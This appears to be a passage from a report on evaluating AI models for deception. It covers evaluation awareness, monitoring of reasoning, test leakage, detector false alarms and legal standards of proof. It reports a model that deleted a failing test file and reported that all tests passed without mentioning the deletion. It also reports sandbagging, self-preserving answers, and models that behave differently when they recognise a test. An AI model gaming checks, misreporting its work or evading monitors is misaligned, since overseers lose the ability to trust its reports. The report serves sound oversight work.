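- Anthropic suppressed patterns linked to awareness in an early version of Mythos Preview. Misaligned behaviour rose moderately, mostly through cooperation with misuse. Deception rose only slightly, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it.
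- *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found no increase in self-preserving answers from either of two models. In one of them the rate fell from 33.2% to 22.4% when researchers suppressed awareness, and to 27.0% when they pushed the other way.

That last result is hard to interpret, because if awareness were driving the answers, steering in opposite directions should have had opposite effects. The intervention may simply have disturbed the model. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) gives another reason for caution. The pattern researchers remove may overlap with the one that produces refusals, so a model could become more compliant without becoming any less aware. Anthropic partly guarded against such problems by also steering with random patterns, which generally had smaller effects.

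Different kinds of evaluation awareness can affect a model's behavior differently. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (Zhuang and Aranguri, 2026) found that the open-weight model Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated them as a test of its ability to follow instructions than when it treated them as a test of its boundaries. An intervention that halves overall awareness may therefore leave the kind that matters unchanged.

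Matched prompts seem the better starting point for most governments. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), statements in the prompt changed a specially built model's behaviour more than changes to its activations did. Telling the model that it was not being evaluated worked much better than telling it that it was deployed, perhaps because a deployed model can still be evaluated.

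If behaviour shifts between the matched runs, the model's recognition of the test has compromised the result. Evaluators can then rebuild the test from real users' tasks and report both rates. If the gap remains, they may have to make no finding. According to a passage quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic withheld full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on three extreme scenarios because the model often recognised them as tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a frontier model for the same reason.

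### Visibility: whether the reasoning shows what drove the answer

Evaluators in the hacking case might also find a plan to fail in the model's reasoning text. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* found that reading this text can be far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone. But the method is becoming less reliable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026), a report on AISI's pre-release tests, found that many of the properties that make it possible to catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

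One of these properties is a model's need to write down its working. 凤凰网 reports that GPT-6 Astra, without written steps, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was problems that would take about six minutes. A model that can reason that much without writing it down could probably also decide to give a false answer without writing that down.

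OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, reports that models that predict text better after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, also reason better without written steps. It also reports that reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over what its reasoning contains. Both abilities are imperfect proxies for how easy a model is to monitor, but Wang and colleagues expect that reading models' reasoning will reveal less as the models become more capable.

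A case from the Mythos Preview system card shows the problem. The model had to make five failing software tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke another test, so it deleted that test's file and reported that all five tests now passed, without mentioning the deletion. In its written reasoning, the model argued that removing a file is different from modifying one, and it never mentioned grading. But the activation tool repeatedly picked up concern about how a grader would treat the deletion. Anthropic did not test whether that concern caused the behaviour, so even here the motive isn't proved.

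Evaluators may not receive a model's actual reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026) recorded in May that OpenAI's API returned only summaries, which can leave out an important sentence, and that Anthropic's API omitted the reasoning of some models by default.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) treats monitoring as a chain of five conditions that must all hold, and advises looking for the earliest one that has failed. An answer that changes with something the reasoning never mentions is a clear warning sign. For example, a model may give one answer when told that its grader rewards completion and another when told that the grader rewards honesty, without mentioning the grader's preference in its reasoning either time. Evaluators should then rely on evidence that doesn't depend on the reasoning, such as recorded commands, activations or fine-tuning results. An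 explicit plan to deceive in the reasoning is still strong evidence.

### Interference: whether the developer influenced the test

If earlier test questions have leaked into a model's training data, the model may behave better on old questions than on new ones. Suppose a model deceives on 4% of 500 questions from last year's evaluation and 15% of 500 equally difficult questions written last week. The difference between 20 and 75 deceptive answers is far too large to be due to chance.

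The European Commission can have a provider's logging disabled where necessary, and an agreement can forbid a developer to store the questions. But evaluators may struggle to check that the developer has complied. New questions are better protection because they don't depend on trusting the developer. Evaluators should keep some of them off the developer's servers until the final run. They should also reword familiar questions, in case a filter recognises the originals.

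Limits on the number of queries can distort a result without any change to the model. If a model deceives in 1 of every 1,000 answers, the chance of seeing no deception in *n* answers is:

0.999ⁿ

If a model deceives in 1 of every 1,000 answers, evaluators who check 300 answers have about a 74% chance of finding no deception. With 3,000 answers, the chance falls to about 5%. As a rule of thumb, when evaluators find no deception in *n* answers, the true rate could still be as high as 3 ÷ *n* at 95% confidence, which is 1% for 300 answers. If a query limit prevents evaluators from detecting the rate that concerns them, they should ask for more queries or report the lowest rate the test could reliably have detected.

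### Innocent explanations for a false answer

A model playing a dishonest salesman says false things because the user asked for them. A model may also misread a file or follow an ambiguous instruction in an unexpected way. For example, if asked whether "the tests" passed, it might run only the tests for the file it had changed and truthfully report on those. Evaluators can remove the fictional setting, clarify the instruction, and ask about the same fact in neutral terms. If the model still gives the false answer, and it had the correct information, deception becomes the better explanation.

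Models may also misbehave because researchers seem to want them to. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) argues that this explains some apparent scheming. In its experiments on an open-weight model, steering towards sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) raised evaluation awareness about as much as steering towards scheming did. Misbehaviour in a scenario full of hints about secret plans is therefore weaker evidence of scheming than the same behaviour in a scenario without such hints.

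Sometimes the test itself is faulty. The AI Security Institute once gave a model a hacking challenge that was accidentally impossible to solve. The model did try to cheat, but its failure to solve the challenge was not evidence of sandbagging. The institute revised the automatic monitor it uses to measure cheating several times to reduce false positives, then checked it against cases that people had identified. It still treats the resulting figures as lower bounds.

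Evaluators can also be too quick to dismiss a flag. peralice at first assumed the automatic graders had bugs, because Fable 5.2 seemed so honest. A closer reading showed that the model had claimed to use slightly different numbers from those in its code, and that the difference mattered. Someone should read each important flagged answer alongside the code or commands it describes.

### How many flags are correct

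Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when deception is rare. Assume that:

- 1 in 1,000 answers is deceptive;
- the detector catches 90% of deceptive answers;
- it wrongly flags 2% of honest ones.

Out of 100,000 answers, 100 are deceptive and the detector catches 90 of them. The other 99,900 are honest, and it wrongly flags 1,998. The share of flags that are correct is:

90 ÷ (90 + 1,998) = 90 ÷ 2,088 ≈ 4.3%

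About 22 of every 23 flags would be wrong. A regulator that published "2,088 deceptive answers" would be overstating the problem about twentyfold.

The result depends heavily on the assumed rate of deception. If 1 in 10 answers were deceptive, as might happen in a test designed to tempt the model, 83% of flags would be correct. A detector whose flags are convincing in such a test can therefore be nearly useless for searching ordinary usage logs.

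A second detector helps a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first's. With the same error rates, it would flag 81 of the 90 real cases the first detector caught but only about 40 of the 1,998 false alarms, so 67% of the cases flagged by both would be real. Two probes trained on similar data probably share many mistakes, so a different kind of evidence, such as recorded commands, is more valuable than another probe.

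Counting flags doesn't avoid the problem. If the detector's true false-alarm rate were 2.1% instead of 2%, a perfectly honest model would produce 2,100 flags, slightly more than the model in the example. To estimate a low rate of deception, evaluators have to check a random sample of flags by hand.

### Three separate conclusions

The result of a test can lead to three different conclusions, and each needs its own evidence.

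| Conclusion | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The model deceived in this test | Proof that it had the correct information; repeated runs; controls for role-play, error and unclear instructions |
| The model tends to deceive in use | A match with the deployed configuration; similar behaviour whether or not the task looks like a test; a rate from realistic tasks or usage logs |
| The provider broke a legal duty | A duty that applied to this provider and model at the time; records of what the provider tested, knew and stated |

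In the hacking case, the 40-point jump shows that the model could do more than it first did. To conclude that it deceived them, the evaluators also need evidence that it held back deliberately, such as a much smaller gain by a trusted model or a score that changes with the stated purpose of the test. To conclude that it also does this for customers, they would have to observe it in the version customers use, on the tasks customers give it, because a model might hold back only on tests of dangerous abilities and report honestly on everything else.

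The legal conclusion concerns the company's conduct, so it can differ from the conclusion about the model. A provider that never checked for sandbagging might breach Article 55 of the EU's AI Act even if its model turned out to be honest.

The test result can still help to prove a breach. If a single training example exposes the hidden ability, the Commission can argue that the provider would have found it by using a standard method, and chose not to. To support that argument, the evaluators need the version of the model that existed when the provider did its own assessment, and evidence that the method was already well known. In EU competition cases, the Commission has to prove the infringement, and the company gets the benefit of the doubt. No court has yet applied a standard of proof to a deception finding under the AI Act, but it would be sensible to prepare for the one used in competition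 cases.

In a California case over a developer's public claim that its model does not sandbag, a test result might show that the claim was false without proving a violation. SB 53 excuses statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, so a developer whose model had deceived it might have a defence. Internal messages showing that staff doubted the claim would matter more than further testing.

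A regulator that wanted to act on a finding by AISI or CAISI would still need its own legal basis and the company's records.

### What a clean result can support

If no test finds deception, the model may be honest, but it may also have recognised the tests, or it may deceive only in situations nobody tried. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

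Evaluators can strengthen a finding of no deception by showing that their methods would have caught a deceptive model. They could train 20 copies of the model to deceive, each in a different way, and have a separate team test the copies without knowing what the training involved. If the team catches 18 of the 20, finding no deception in the original model with the same tests is meaningful evidence, but if it catches only five, that finding is nearly worthless. Deception that a model developed by itself may still be harder to find than deception that researchers trained into it.

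The wording of a clean finding should reflect these limits. Evaluators could defend the statement "We found no deception in 3,000 answers to coding and hacking tasks from the release version, using methods that caught 18 of 20 prepared models", but "The model is honest" would overstate the result.
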